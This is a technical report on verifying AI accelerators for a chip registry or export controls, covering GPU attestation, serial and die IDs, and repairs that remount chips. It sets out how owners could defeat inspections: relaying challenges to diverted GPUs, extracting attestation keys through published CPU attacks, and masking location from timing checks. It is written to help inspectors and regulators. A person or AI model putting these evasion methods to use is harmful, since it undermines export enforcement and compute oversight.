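Nvidia can also decide who gets access. It announced that all three online services would require an API key, a code tied to a customer account, from 15 August 2025. According to Intel's documentation from June 2026, the key is still optional for the Remote Attestation Service, but service without one may be slow or unreliable.

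Through the online service, Nvidia collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, according to the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to the service. Nvidia therefore receives evidence of which GPU was checked and roughly where the request came from, though it promises to delete the data once the service no longer needs it. An owner who has diverted a GPU can avoid sending Nvidia this data by never using the service.

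Device certificates may outlast the services used to verify them. In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires at the end of 9999, while the certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027. A registry can store a GPU's public key for as long as the hardware lasts, but someone has to keep the reference files current. Nvidia also has to revoke a bad device certificate, since it can't wait for the certificate to expire.

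### Reading a failed check

A failed check isn't proof of fraud, and the inspector should look at which part failed.

| What failed | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain or signature | The device isn't a genuine Nvidia GPU, or someone altered the report | Damaged data, or a verifier with the wrong root |
| Nonce | The owner sent an old report | Software mixed up two requests |
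| Revocation | Nvidia withdrew trust in this GPU or in an authority above it | The verifier couldn't reach Nvidia's server |
| Reference values | Altered or withdrawn firmware | Outdated software, or the memory repair on Hopper GPUs |

The first two rows concern identity, so an inspector should try to resolve them before leaving the site. A mismatch in the reference values is less urgent for a registry, because the GPU may still have proved that it holds the right key.

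Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request, and its sample result uses the same nonce for both GPUs shown. An inspector should therefore confirm that all eight identifiers differ. Otherwise one GPU could, in principle, sign several reports in place of missing GPUs.

### What a pass proves

A passing check proves that the report was signed after the verifier chose the nonce, with a private key Nvidia had certified for one GPU. It also shows that Nvidia hadn't revoked the certificates and that the measurements in the report matched Nvidia's values for that firmware. This is far stronger evidence of identity than a serial number, because even an administrator who controls the whole server can't produce a passing report without access to a genuine GPU.

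This proof of identity depends on the GPU's private key still being secret. Nvidia's design accounts for attackers who control the host's software and the BMC, install other firmware or intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not for those who open the chip package and probe its circuits. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a hardware-security laboratory with a government's budget could afford to ruin some GPUs.

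Passing the check doesn't show who owns the GPU, whether other GPUs are hidden in the next room, or what will happen after the inspector leaves. It also doesn't show which server the GPU is in. Intel notes that the GPU's driver must run on the same server as the GPU, but the program that requests the check can run on a different machine.

Gu and colleagues explain that confidential computing does not protect against the physical removal of a GPU, which it treats as denial of service, an attack that stops a customer's work without exposing any data. That is reasonable for a hospital renting a GPU, because its records stay secret if someone removes the GPU. But a regulator wants to detect the removal, and a GPU that has moved to another country can still sign a fresh challenge if the owner forwards it.

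## Stolen keys and relayed answers

Engineers call this kind of forwarding a relay. An owner could register eight H100s at a data centre in Malaysia and then send them to Shanghai. When a regulator challenges the server in Malaysia, a program there passes each challenge over the internet to a GPU in Shanghai and returns the signed report as if a local GPU had produced it. The signatures are valid and the nonces are fresh because genuine GPUs answered, but the regulator is misled about where those GPUs are.

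The owner could also copy the private key out of each GPU before shipping it. A program in Malaysia could then sign the reports without contacting Shanghai. Either way, the owner can claim that the registered GPUs never left. A relay takes much less skill, since anyone who controls the server's software can set one up. But it requires the GPUs to stay switched on and connected, and whoever has them to cooperate. Copied keys work without the GPUs or the buyers' cooperation.

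### One GPU's key and the maker's key

Nvidia certifies a separate key for each GPU, so a copied key lets an owner impersonate only that GPU. An owner who has diverted a thousand GPUs would need to extract a thousand keys without breaking the GPUs, because nobody will buy a broken one. Loading one key onto ten machines would only produce ten answers with the same identity.

It also matters which of the GPU's keys the thief gets. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a verifier who insists on newer firmware can shut out a thief who has only that key. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, so a thief who has it could create and certify new attestation keys and claim to be running any firmware version.

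Nvidia's own signing keys would be far more useful to a forger. With the key that signs the device certificates of individual GPUs, a thief could create key pairs on a laptop, sign a certificate for each, and pass off any number of nonexistent GPUs as genuine. No GPU needs to contain this key, so opening GPUs shouldn't reveal it. A thief would have to break into Nvidia's systems or recruit an insider. Nvidia could then revoke the stolen key's certificate, but every genuine GPU certified with that key would fail the check too.

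A registry that stores public keys can also detect invented GPUs, because their keys wouldn't be on its list. A copied key would pass this check because it belongs to a registered GPU.

### Keys taken from server processors

The best evidence on how hard it is to steal an attestation key comes from server CPUs. Intel and AMD processors offer confidential computing and sign attestation reports, much as Nvidia's GPUs do. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its newer TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine.

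*SGX.fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues) describes numerous hardware attacks on SGX and repeated patches from Intel. AMD's early systems signed reports with a single fixed key. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), researchers showed in 2019 that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract that key and forge reports for any version. In 2021 some of the same researchers used electrical interference to obtain the attestation secrets of three generations of AMD processors, and in 2023 some of them applied a similar technique to the security component built into AMD's consumer processors.

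Three studies published in autumn 2025 exploited weaknesses in how server processors encrypt the data in their memory modules. All three attacks required someone to attach hardware to the server.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took no more than 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a hacker with the key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

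Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, gave the researchers access to memory that SGX should have protected and broke AMD's attestation on fully patched machines. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros. The researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker needs only brief access to the machine, and that a data-centre technician would have this, as would a supplier while the memory modules are being made or shipped.

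Both of these attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, again with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes *TEE.fail* as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system. On AMD's newest processors, the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, a smaller result because the keys belonged to the program and not to the processor.

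Shen and Qin used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version. The attacker needs control of the server's software and firmware, which every owner has. Shen and Qin have published their code, so repeating the attack probably takes much less skill than finding it did.

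| Study | What the researchers obtained | Physical access | Equipment cost | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An SGX attestation key from an Intel processor | Needed, to attach hardware | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope and plans no CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability |
| Battering RAM | Access to SGX-protected memory on Intel; broken attestation on AMD | Needed, for a short time | Under €50 | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
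| TEE.fail | Attestation keys from Intel processors; a program's signing keys on AMD | Needed, along with control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope; AMD plans no mitigations |
| Shen and Qin | The root secret behind an AMD processor's attestation keys | None | Nothing beyond the server | AMD told them that no action was necessary |

AMD explained its reply to Shen and Qin by noting that their attack depends on a vulnerability it had disclosed in 2021. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that keeps its own servers updated, but much less useful to an inspector, because a dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then sign reports that falsely show the latest version. AMD can't repair the flawed start-up code in processors it has already sold, because the factory writes that code permanently into the chip.

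### The keys inside AI accelerators

Nobody appears to have published an extraction of the device identity key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU or any other AI accelerator. Extraction is probably harder than in the 2025 attacks, which relied on memory modules that plug into the server's main board. An H100's main memory is inside the sealed chip package, so an attacker would probably have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues warn is likely to ruin the chip.

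The lack of a published attack that extracts an Nvidia GPU's keys is still fairly weak evidence that the keys are secure. Few university teams can afford to ruin several H100s, and Nvidia's closed firmware makes the GPU slow to study. A government laboratory that succeeded would have no reason to announce it. AMD had also protected Milan's root secret against direct reading, and researchers took several years to get around that. Tee and Happel developed their timing fingerprints because they expect someone with physical access could extract a GPU's keys.

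An attacker may not need the GPU's key to defeat an Nvidia check. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They ran GPU work without any of the promised protections, and the attestation still passed.

They could do this because a GPU's report doesn't identify the server it is in. Customers who need to link the two rely on the server's main processor. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one such design, for a network in which strangers supply the machines. The server places the GPU's report inside a report that the Intel processor signs, and repeats this attestation about every 72 minutes. But an owner who has stolen the processor's key can sign a false outer report around a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. Repeating the check doesn't prevent this, because the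 owner can request a new GPU report each time.

### Why physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD say they did not design these protections to withstand someone with physical access. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the DDR5 study, and AMD gave it as the reason for offering no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia makes a similar exclusion for attackers who open the chip package.

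This is a sensible limit for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. The cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose customers if anyone caught it attacking them. The hospital mainly needs protection from hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators, who would attack through software. It can choose a different company if it doesn't like the physical security. Intel advises customers to understand what physically protects the platforms they trust, and suggests that platform owners identify the certificates they hold to show which machines they control.

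An inspector can't use this advice, because the owner of the building is the suspect. The owner doesn't have to get past any guards, can work for months between inspections, and can practise on spare machines. WireTap takes 45 minutes a machine, so one technician could extract the keys of a thousand servers in 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks. These are processor keys, but a comparable method for GPUs, if somebody found one, might take similarly little labour. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security work has aimed to protect the user, who may be the attacker here.

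Blockchain services that use these processors have the same problem, since many let anyone add a machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, several are now adding checks that the hardware is in a known cloud company's data centre, or accepting only listed processors from secure sites. This helps because the cloud company does not gain from the fraud. A chip registry also lists accepted hardware, but the listed chips may belong to the people it is meant to police.

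Some verification plans therefore do not depend on keys alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites and does not rely on hardware signing keys "as the only layer of defense". Under this plan, inspectors would confirm that devices are wired and installed correctly, without examining the silicon in depth.

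### Timing a relay

An owner can't relay a challenge faster than light, which travels about 200 km a millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so every 100 km between the verifier and the chip adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so GPUs there would answer a challenge from Kuala Lumpur at least 37 milliseconds later than GPUs in the same room as the verifier. Real cables don't follow a straight line, so the delay would normally be longer.

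A verifier can turn a measured time into a maximum distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × (round trip − fastest signing time), with both times in milliseconds

If a reply takes 62 milliseconds and the GPU needs at least 50 to produce a signed report, the GPU is no more than 1,200 km away. The method can show that a chip is near but not that it is far, since a congested network also delays replies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if its replies are too slow to rule that out.

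A quick reply can also disprove a claimed location. If a GPU answers a server in Shanghai within five milliseconds, it can't be in Malaysia. Alpay and Alpay use timing this way and combine it with evidence about which network the machine belongs to. This would catch a careless owner, but a careful one can delay the reply.

#### Variation in signing time

The GPU must assemble and sign its report before replying, and the verifier has to know how long that takes. Suppose the time varies between 50 and 90 milliseconds. The 40-millisecond spread corresponds to 4,000 km, so the verifier couldn't tell from a single reply whether it came from a slow GPU in Malaysia or a fast one in Shanghai.

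Repeating the challenge helps because random delays only add time. After a hundred attempts, the quickest reply should be close to the GPU's minimum signing time plus the travel time. But repetition doesn't remove consistent differences. Signing may be faster on one firmware version than another, or on an idle GPU than a busy one. If the verifier assumes that signing takes at least 50 milliseconds and the owner's GPU signs in 40, the owner can hide it 1,000 km further away than the formula suggests. A regulator would need to measure each model's fastest signing time on a trusted machine, and repeat the measurements after firmware updates.

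Cryptographers have a better solution, called distance bounding, which takes the signature out of the timed step. The GPU first commits to a secret random value. The verifier then sends another random value, and the GPU immediately returns a simple combination of the two. Only this exchange is timed, and the GPU signs a record of it afterwards. A computer in Malaysia couldn't answer early on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai, because it wouldn't have the secret value. Nvidia would probably have to add such an exchange to the GPU's firmware.

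#### Checking from a distance

A remote regulator also has to allow for internet delays between the chip and the landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations that send the challenges. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version of this check has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

*AI Compute Governance* gives an example with a six-millisecond limit on the round trip. It assumes that ordinary internet connections take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre each way, six times the minimum for light in fibre. A chip on an ordinary connection must therefore be within 100 km of the landmark to pass, but one on a perfectly straight private fibre could pass from 600 km away. O'Gara and colleagues warn that owners could rent private lines or use satellite links to make a chip seem closer, possibly with help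 from an internet provider. They recommend using many landmarks and measurements to make it harder to fake one location consistently.

Relays over short distances are harder to detect by timing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a case study of Japan and China. Fukuoka is only about 880 km from Shanghai, so a relay between them might add as little as nine milliseconds. Under the six-millisecond limit, three milliseconds of unnoticed variation in signing time would be enough to hide the relay. Timing is practically useless if the genuine GPU is in another building in the same city, because 10 km adds only a tenth of a millisecond.

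A simpler defence is for an on-site inspector to disconnect the server from every outside network and send the challenge through a cable. If the server was relaying answers, they should stop, unless the owner has hidden a radio link. This works even if the genuine GPUs are next door.

Timing checks and disconnection do not expose a copied key, because the program that holds it can answer from inside the server. If it answers too quickly, the owner can add a delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes AI chips with built-in enforcement hardware, argues that better physical protection of the identity key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

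### Revoking a copied key

If Nvidia revokes a GPU's certificate because someone has copied the key, both the copy and the original will fail the check. The GPU will still compute normally for its user in Shanghai, but its owner in Malaysia can't use that identity to pass further inspections.

Revoking a GPU's key can hurt an honest owner, because a previous owner or a repair technician might have copied it. Nvidia can't write a new key into fuses already set at the factory, so the GPU would still work but could no longer prove its identity. The registry would have to rely on the module's serial number and regular visits.

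A flaw that affects a whole model is a much bigger problem, because Nvidia can hardly revoke millions of certificates that data centres rely on. If the flaw exposed only attestation keys, Nvidia could release new firmware and verifiers could reject older versions. AMD designed SEV-SNP similarly, so that each firmware version has its own key and nobody can calculate a newer version's key from an older one. This protection fails on Milan because Shen and Qin extracted the root secret that every version's key comes from. If someone found an easy way to extract device identity keys from H100s, verifiers might have to stop trusting H100 certificates altogether.

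Nvidia can revoke a key only if somebody notices the theft. The clearest sign of theft is two answers signed with the same key from distant places at almost the same moment. One GPU could relay answers to both places, but at least one of the answers would arrive late. A careful owner will avoid giving this sign by never letting the diverted GPU answer a challenge.

Other signs are less direct. A program may sign with unusually regular timing, or report a firmware version that doesn't match the server's driver. The program can't do the GPU's work, so a memory or speed test would expose a server with no GPUs, but not one with unregistered GPUs of the same model. Extracting the key might leave marks on the chip package, but the marked GPU would be in Shanghai, where the inspector can't see it.

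Evidence from the GPU's actual location could be more useful. If a registry recorded UUIDs, a scan like Lava's might find a registered GPU at a Chinese address while a server in Malaysia was still answering challenges with its key. Investigators who got hold of the GPU could disconnect it and challenge the Malaysian server again. If the server could no longer answer, the owner had been relaying challenges to the GPU, but if it still answered with the same key, someone had copied the key.

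## Identifiers on accelerators and processors from other makers

A registry limited to Nvidia's GPUs would miss a growing share of the world's AI computing power. An inspector might also find AMD's Instinct accelerators, Intel's Gaudi, Huawei's Ascend, or chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. The servers' main processors are also useful, because AMD and Intel run certificate services for them that outsiders can use. AMD describes its processors' certificates in far more detail than the attestation on its accelerators.

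### AMD Instinct accelerators

AMD's counterpart to nvidia-smi is amd-smi. According to AMD, it can report each GPU's UUID, "ASIC serial", product serial and FRU ID. The ASIC serial seems to belong to the chip, because the program lists it with the chip's other properties. It lists the product serial and FRU ID with the board's properties.

AMD's sample output comes from a server with four MI300A processors, each of which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. The output shows a 16-digit hexadecimal ASIC serial but "N/A" for the product serial and FRU ID. AMD says "N/A" can mean either that a number doesn't apply to the hardware or that the installed software can't read it. The MI300A plugs into a socket on the server's main board, so it may have no module board to carry those numbers. The package contains several computing dies but has one ASIC serial, so a registry that used this number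 would count packages rather than dies, as with Blackwell.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, the driver reads a GPU's serial number from the board's FRU data, which works only on "certain server cards". On GPUs from AMD's GFX9 generation onwards, it also provides a "unique ID" that will "persist from machine to machine". An inspector who moved a GPU to a trusted server should therefore see the same unique ID there.

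The unique ID and serial number are easy to confuse because, for AMD's data-centre GPUs since the MI100, the Linux driver uses the unique ID as the default serial number. The serial number field could therefore contain a board number on one GPU and a chip number on another. If a workshop moved both chips to new boards, the board number would stay with the old board, while the chip number would probably move with the chip. A registry should store the unique ID and serial number separately. If they are identical, the driver probably didn't find a board serial number.

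People who rent AMD GPUs can also read some of these numbers. AMD's *ASIC & Board Static Information* lists the query for the chip's serial number as available inside virtual machines. The GPU's owner still controls what the virtual machine reports, so these numbers need the same precautions as those from Nvidia's tool.

#### Signed answers from AMD's GPUs

AMD has advertised cryptographic checks on its newest accelerators, but its descriptions are too brief for an inspector to use. AMD lists "device-level attestation" among the security features of Helios, a rack design with 72 MI455X GPUs. The company doesn't explain who issues the certificates or whether an outsider can request a signed report. AMD gives the MI455X's launch date as 23 July 2026, so few inspectors will have seen one.

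A page from Hot Aisle, a company that rents out AMD GPUs, says the older MI355X has protections that "verify hardware authenticity" and allow only trusted firmware to run. This could mean a certified key like the H100's, or a check that only the server itself can make. An inspector would need to see the protocol and AMD's root certificate to tell which.

AMD's *SPDM Attestation* documents such a protocol for at least one other accelerator, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. The card answers requests for measurements through the same SPDM standard that Nvidia uses, and a signed reference file lists an expected value for each numbered measurement. This makes it plausible that Instinct GPUs work in a similar way, but doesn't show that they do.

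Tracing a Helios rack may also involve more companies than tracing a single server. AMD calls Helios a reference design and leaves other manufacturers to build and sell racks under their own brands, so the rack's serial number will come from the builder. Each rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. An investigator who found a rack plate would have to ask the builder who bought the rack and which GPUs went into each tray. AMD would probably know only which builder received the GPUs.

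### The chip ID in AMD's server processors

AMD's EPYC server processors have a much better documented identity. As part of SEV-SNP, each processor has a signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and AMD supplies the key's certificate on a public website.

To check an AMD processor, an inspector starts a protected virtual machine on the server and requests a report containing a fresh nonce. The signed report includes a field called CHIP_ID, which Go software documented on pkg.go.dev uses to build the web address of the processor's certificate. The inspector downloads the certificate, checks AMD's signature on it and checks the processor's signature on the report.

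AMD has a root key for each product, such as Milan or Genoa. The root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the processor's certificate. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes ordinary web requests for all three certificates in this chain and for a list of those AMD has revoked. It mentions a limit on how quickly someone can repeat a request, but no account or API key. An inspector from a country that distrusts AMD can therefore run the whole check without AMD's permission, but still has to trust AMD's root key.

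AMD gives each Turin processor, the newest generation in the specification, a random 64-bit number called a public serial number. The service returns an error for an ID that doesn't exist, so an inspector can quickly reject an invented one. A forger could also use the service to test guesses, but even if AMD had sold 100 million Turin processors, a random guess would match one of them only about once in 180 billion attempts.

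#### What a registry should store

A registry can identify an Nvidia GPU by the public key in its device identity certificate. The same method would work badly for AMD's processors, because their Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) changes with the firmware. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each certificate covers one physical processor with a particular set of AMD firmware.

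The certificate isn't permanent either. AMD creates a new one for every request, doesn't keep a copy, and gives every certificate the serial number zero. Each is valid for seven years from about the time of the request, so two people who look up the same processor a month apart will get different certificates for the same key.

The hardware ID is the part to record, because it appears in every certificate for the processor, whatever the firmware version. It is 64 bytes long on Milan, Genoa and Siena, and 8 bytes long on Turin. Software that cut the older IDs down to 8 bytes could confuse one processor with another.

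AMD also lets customers download certificates for firmware versions it hasn't released yet, so that they can update their servers without waiting. If the registry already has the hardware IDs, an inspector visiting a site without internet access could download the certificates for the likely firmware versions beforehand and check the reports on a laptop.

#### Keys that identify a cloud company

A valid AMD signature may identify a cloud company instead of a processor. AMD also issues cloud companies a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which is unique to one company and one set of firmware versions, according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). The VLEK certificate has a field for the company's identity where the VCEK certificate has the hardware ID.

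A shared signing key works well for a customer who wants to know that a virtual machine is running on a particular cloud company's AMD hardware. It is nearly useless for a registry, because thousands of processors could sign with the same key, and someone who copied it from one of them could sign on behalf of all the others.

According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the virtual machine requesting a report can specify which of the two keys signs it. An inspector should ask for the VCEK and treat a report signed with the cloud company's key as a failed identity check. The company may have an innocent reason for preferring its own key, but the inspector still won't know which processor produced the report.

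Because of Shen and Qin's software attack, even a VCEK report is weak evidence if it comes from a Milan processor the suspect owns. Reports from later generations are better evidence.

### Intel's processors and Gaudi accelerators

Intel's server processors also have certificates that lead back to an Intel root. Intel distributes them through its Provisioning Certification Service. A customer needs a subscription key to download the certificate for an individual machine, but the signed report usually includes that certificate. The revocation lists and the data on current firmware are available without a key, so an outsider can normally verify the report without an account.

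Several recent Xeon processors in one server can share a platform key, so a single Intel certificate identifies the whole set. This is convenient for a list of servers, but there may be fewer certificates than processors. If one processor is replaced, the owner may have to register the platform with Intel again and would need to explain the change to the registry.

Intel's management tool for its Gaudi AI accelerators, hl-smi, reports a serial number and a UUID. Both reach the inspector through the owner's driver. Intel's Linux driver for Gaudi also defines a request for a signed report on how the device started up. The caller supplies a nonce, and the reply has space for a signature, a public key and a certificate. This suggests that at least some Gaudi accelerators can answer a fresh challenge. The driver doesn't show which models do so in practice, who signed the certificate or whether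 Intel would help an outsider check it.

Intel has a general attestation service, but its guide to GPU attestation lists only Nvidia accelerators. A registry that covered Intel's own Gaudi accelerators would need a separate procedure.

### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

A registry for export enforcement could leave out Huawei's Ascend accelerators, because that enforcement mostly concerns American-designed chips that reach China. An agreement that limited computing power in both the United States and China would have to cover them, because Chinese companies use them for the same kind of work as American-designed chips.

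Huawei's management software reports a die ID and an "electronic label", Huawei's version of FRU data, which includes the product name, manufacturer, production date and serial number. An inspector could record the die ID and serial number on a first visit and look for new combinations on the next, which would suggest that a workshop had moved a chip to another board.

It is unclear whether an owner can rewrite the electronic label. Until someone shows otherwise, an inspector should assume a capable owner can, as with other makers' FRU data.

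Even if every Ascend accelerator had a certificate, inspectors might not trust it. Huawei would presumably hold the root key, so an American inspector would have to trust that Huawei had certified only real devices. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia's root key.

### When the maker owns the accelerators

Google designs accelerators called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Both companies use their own chips, and customers mainly rent them over the internet. Renters don't receive the hardware, so they have no module to put in a trusted machine and no invoice listing serial numbers.

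Both companies have systems for checking their own servers. Google installs Titan security chips, which check a machine's start-up firmware and give the machine a cryptographic identity. Google can use this identity to keep an altered server off its network. Outsiders could not use these checks for a registry unless Google published certificates that name individual TPUs.

Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and security work from the server's main processor to separate cards and a security chip. Nitro can also sign a document describing the software in a customer's protected environment. Amazon publishes the root certificate, so the customer can check the signature independently. The document covers the customer's software and virtual machine but doesn't certify the Trainium chips attached to that machine.

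#### A company vouching for itself

Suppose a data-centre owner in Malaysia has 1,000 Nvidia GPUs. The owner may want to deceive an inspector but can't create Nvidia certificates, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to create false ones for a customer. Attestation is useful here because the company that signs the certificates is not the company under inspection.

In an inspection of its TPUs, Google would be both the company that certifies the chips and the company being inspected. Because it already has the signing key, it could certify 1,000 keys that exist only in software, and every signature would be valid. The certificates would still be good evidence against tampering by an outside hacker or an unauthorized chip swap by a technician, but they would not be independent evidence that Google itself was honest.

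The main risk with TPUs is probably that their owner leaves real chips off its declaration, rather than listing chips that don't exist. If an agreement capped each company at 100,000 accelerators, a company could cheat by running another 20,000 and not listing them. All 100,000 listed chips could pass a cryptographic check without any spoofing. An owner of Nvidia GPUs could hide some too, but Nvidia's sales records would show how many it had bought. A company that makes accelerators for itself has no sales to compare with its declaration.

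Inspectors would have to look for records at the company's suppliers. The foundry has records of how many wafers it processed, and the memory makers have records of how much they delivered. These figures give only an approximate total, because some dies fail testing and some memory goes into spares, but they at least come from companies other than the one being inspected. Inspectors could also visit the buildings and count the hardware.

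#### Certificates from someone other than the maker

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, could help a little. It describes devices that can hold certificates for their identity keys from several issuers. The maker issues the first certificate, and a data-centre operator and a customer who leases the device can each add one. People from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft.

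An operator that issues its own device certificates could check devices from five makers against one root certificate. If a thief later stole a maker's signing key, the operator could still recognise the devices it had certified before the theft. The Open Compute Project notes that the operator still has to trust the maker when issuing those certificates.

A regulator could use the same arrangement. After examining a TPU in person, an inspector would sign a certificate for its public key, and the TPU would present that certificate at the next visit. The regulator would know that this was the device it had examined, without relying on Google's word each time, provided nobody had copied the private key. The arrangement wouldn't reveal any TPUs that Google had never shown to the inspector.

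The draft could also mislead inspectors of Nvidia or AMD hardware. If a device can hold a certificate from its owner, a report that leads back to the owner's root proves only that the owner has vouched for the device. The inspector should select the maker's certificate, which the design allows on each request, and check that the root belongs to the maker.

It also matters which key a regulator certifies. Some designs have two identity keys. One depends on a secret from the factory, and the other also depends on random data that the operator can burn into fuses when the device arrives. The second key protects the operator if someone copied the factory secret during shipping. But if the operator later changes the random data, that key changes too, and a regulator that had certified it would see what looks like a new device. A regulator should therefore certify the factory key, or both. The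 draft still lacks several sections and doesn't cover revocation.

### Comparison by maker

In the table, "unclear" means that the maker's public documentation does not establish whether the feature exists. The feature may still exist, since makers often share security details only with customers. "Outside verification" means that someone with no account and no special relationship with the maker can check a signed response from the device.

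| Maker and generation | Printed serial | Stored serial | Die or chip ID | Device certificate | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the source of the reported ID is unclear | Yes | Yes for identity; firmware checks need data from Nvidia |
| AMD Instinct MI300A | Unclear | "N/A" in AMD's sample | Yes, one per package | Unclear | Unclear |
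| AMD Instinct MI355X | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, the driver's unique ID | Unclear; Hot Aisle's page mentions authenticity checks | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear; AMD advertises attestation | Unclear |
| AMD EPYC, Milan to Turin | Yes, under the heatsink | The hardware ID serves this purpose | Yes | Yes, for each processor and firmware version | Yes, but unsafe for Milan |
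| Intel Xeon with SGX or TDX | Yes, under the heatsink | Unclear | Yes, in the certificate | Yes, sometimes one for several processors | Yes, in most cases |
| Intel Gaudi | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably on some models | Unclear |
| Google TPU | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For the server, through Titan; unclear for the TPU | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Nitro signs for the customer's software | For Nitro's document, not for the chip |
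| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Yes, in the electronic label | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

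## Tying a chip to its board, server and rack

An accelerator's identifiers belong to different pieces of hardware, and repairs put those pieces together in new combinations. A registry that stores only one kind of identifier will therefore miss some of the changes.

| Event | Server serial number | Module serial number | Die ID or device key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces the server's main board | Unchanged, if the technician copies it to the new board | Unchanged | Unchanged |
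| A technician moves a module to another server | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The maker replaces a faulty module under warranty | Unchanged | New | New |
| A workshop moves the chip package to another board | Unchanged | New | Unchanged |

A registry of server serial numbers would miss all four events. A registry with all three kinds of number would still miss a module's move to another server unless it also recorded which server each module was in.

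### Repairs and warranty replacements

About a dozen small companies in China repair Nvidia data-centre GPUs that the United States has banned from sale there, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. One of them repairs up to 500 GPUs a month, mostly H100s, and advertises a test room for 256 servers that imitates its customers' data centres. To test a repaired module there, technicians presumably install it in one of the company's own servers, so for a while the module is in a machine that no customer's records mention.

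Nvidia can't legally repair or replace these GPUs in China. Elsewhere it usually replaces a defective GPU during the warranty, which normally lasts three years. So after the same fault, a customer in Malaysia might get a different module with a new serial number, while a customer in Shanghai might get the original module back with its old serial number and perhaps some new parts.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would need 200 to 500 repairs a year. The rate is probably lower in a well-kept data centre, because many of the GPUs in China have run around the clock for years and repair companies see mostly the broken ones. But even at 20 repairs a year per 1,000 GPUs, a registry of a million GPUs would have to record 20,000 changes a year.

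### Chips that move to new boards

Remounting a chip on a new board is rarer and causes more confusion in a registry. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video of a production line at CT, a Shenzhen company that turns RTX 5090 gaming cards into cards for AI servers. Workers test each card and discard the defective ones. They then remove the cooler, lift the chip package and memory chips off the board, clean them, and solder them to a new board that fits better in a server. They test each finished card for 24 hours.

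Chinese factories had earlier done the same with the RTX 4090, but the work doesn't always take a factory. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how a technician moved an RTX 4090's chip package to a new board from a kit, added memory chips from defective cards and loaded leaked, modified firmware. The card ended up with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. The work needs specialised soldering skills and good equipment, but the kit costs less than a tenth of the price of a new card.

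After a conversion, the working GPU is on a board with a new serial number or none, and the original number stays with the old board, which can't compute anything without its GPU. TechPowerUp reports that the RTX 4090 conversions sent large numbers of stripped boards and coolers to Chinese resellers at very low prices. A stripped board may still have its genuine label and the memory chip that stores its serial number, so a forger could buy one to make a convincing dummy.

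The die ID would connect the two boards only if somebody had recorded it with the original serial number. Without that record, an inspector might still notice a board design that the named manufacturer never sold, an amount of memory that model was never sold with, or firmware that Nvidia never released for it.

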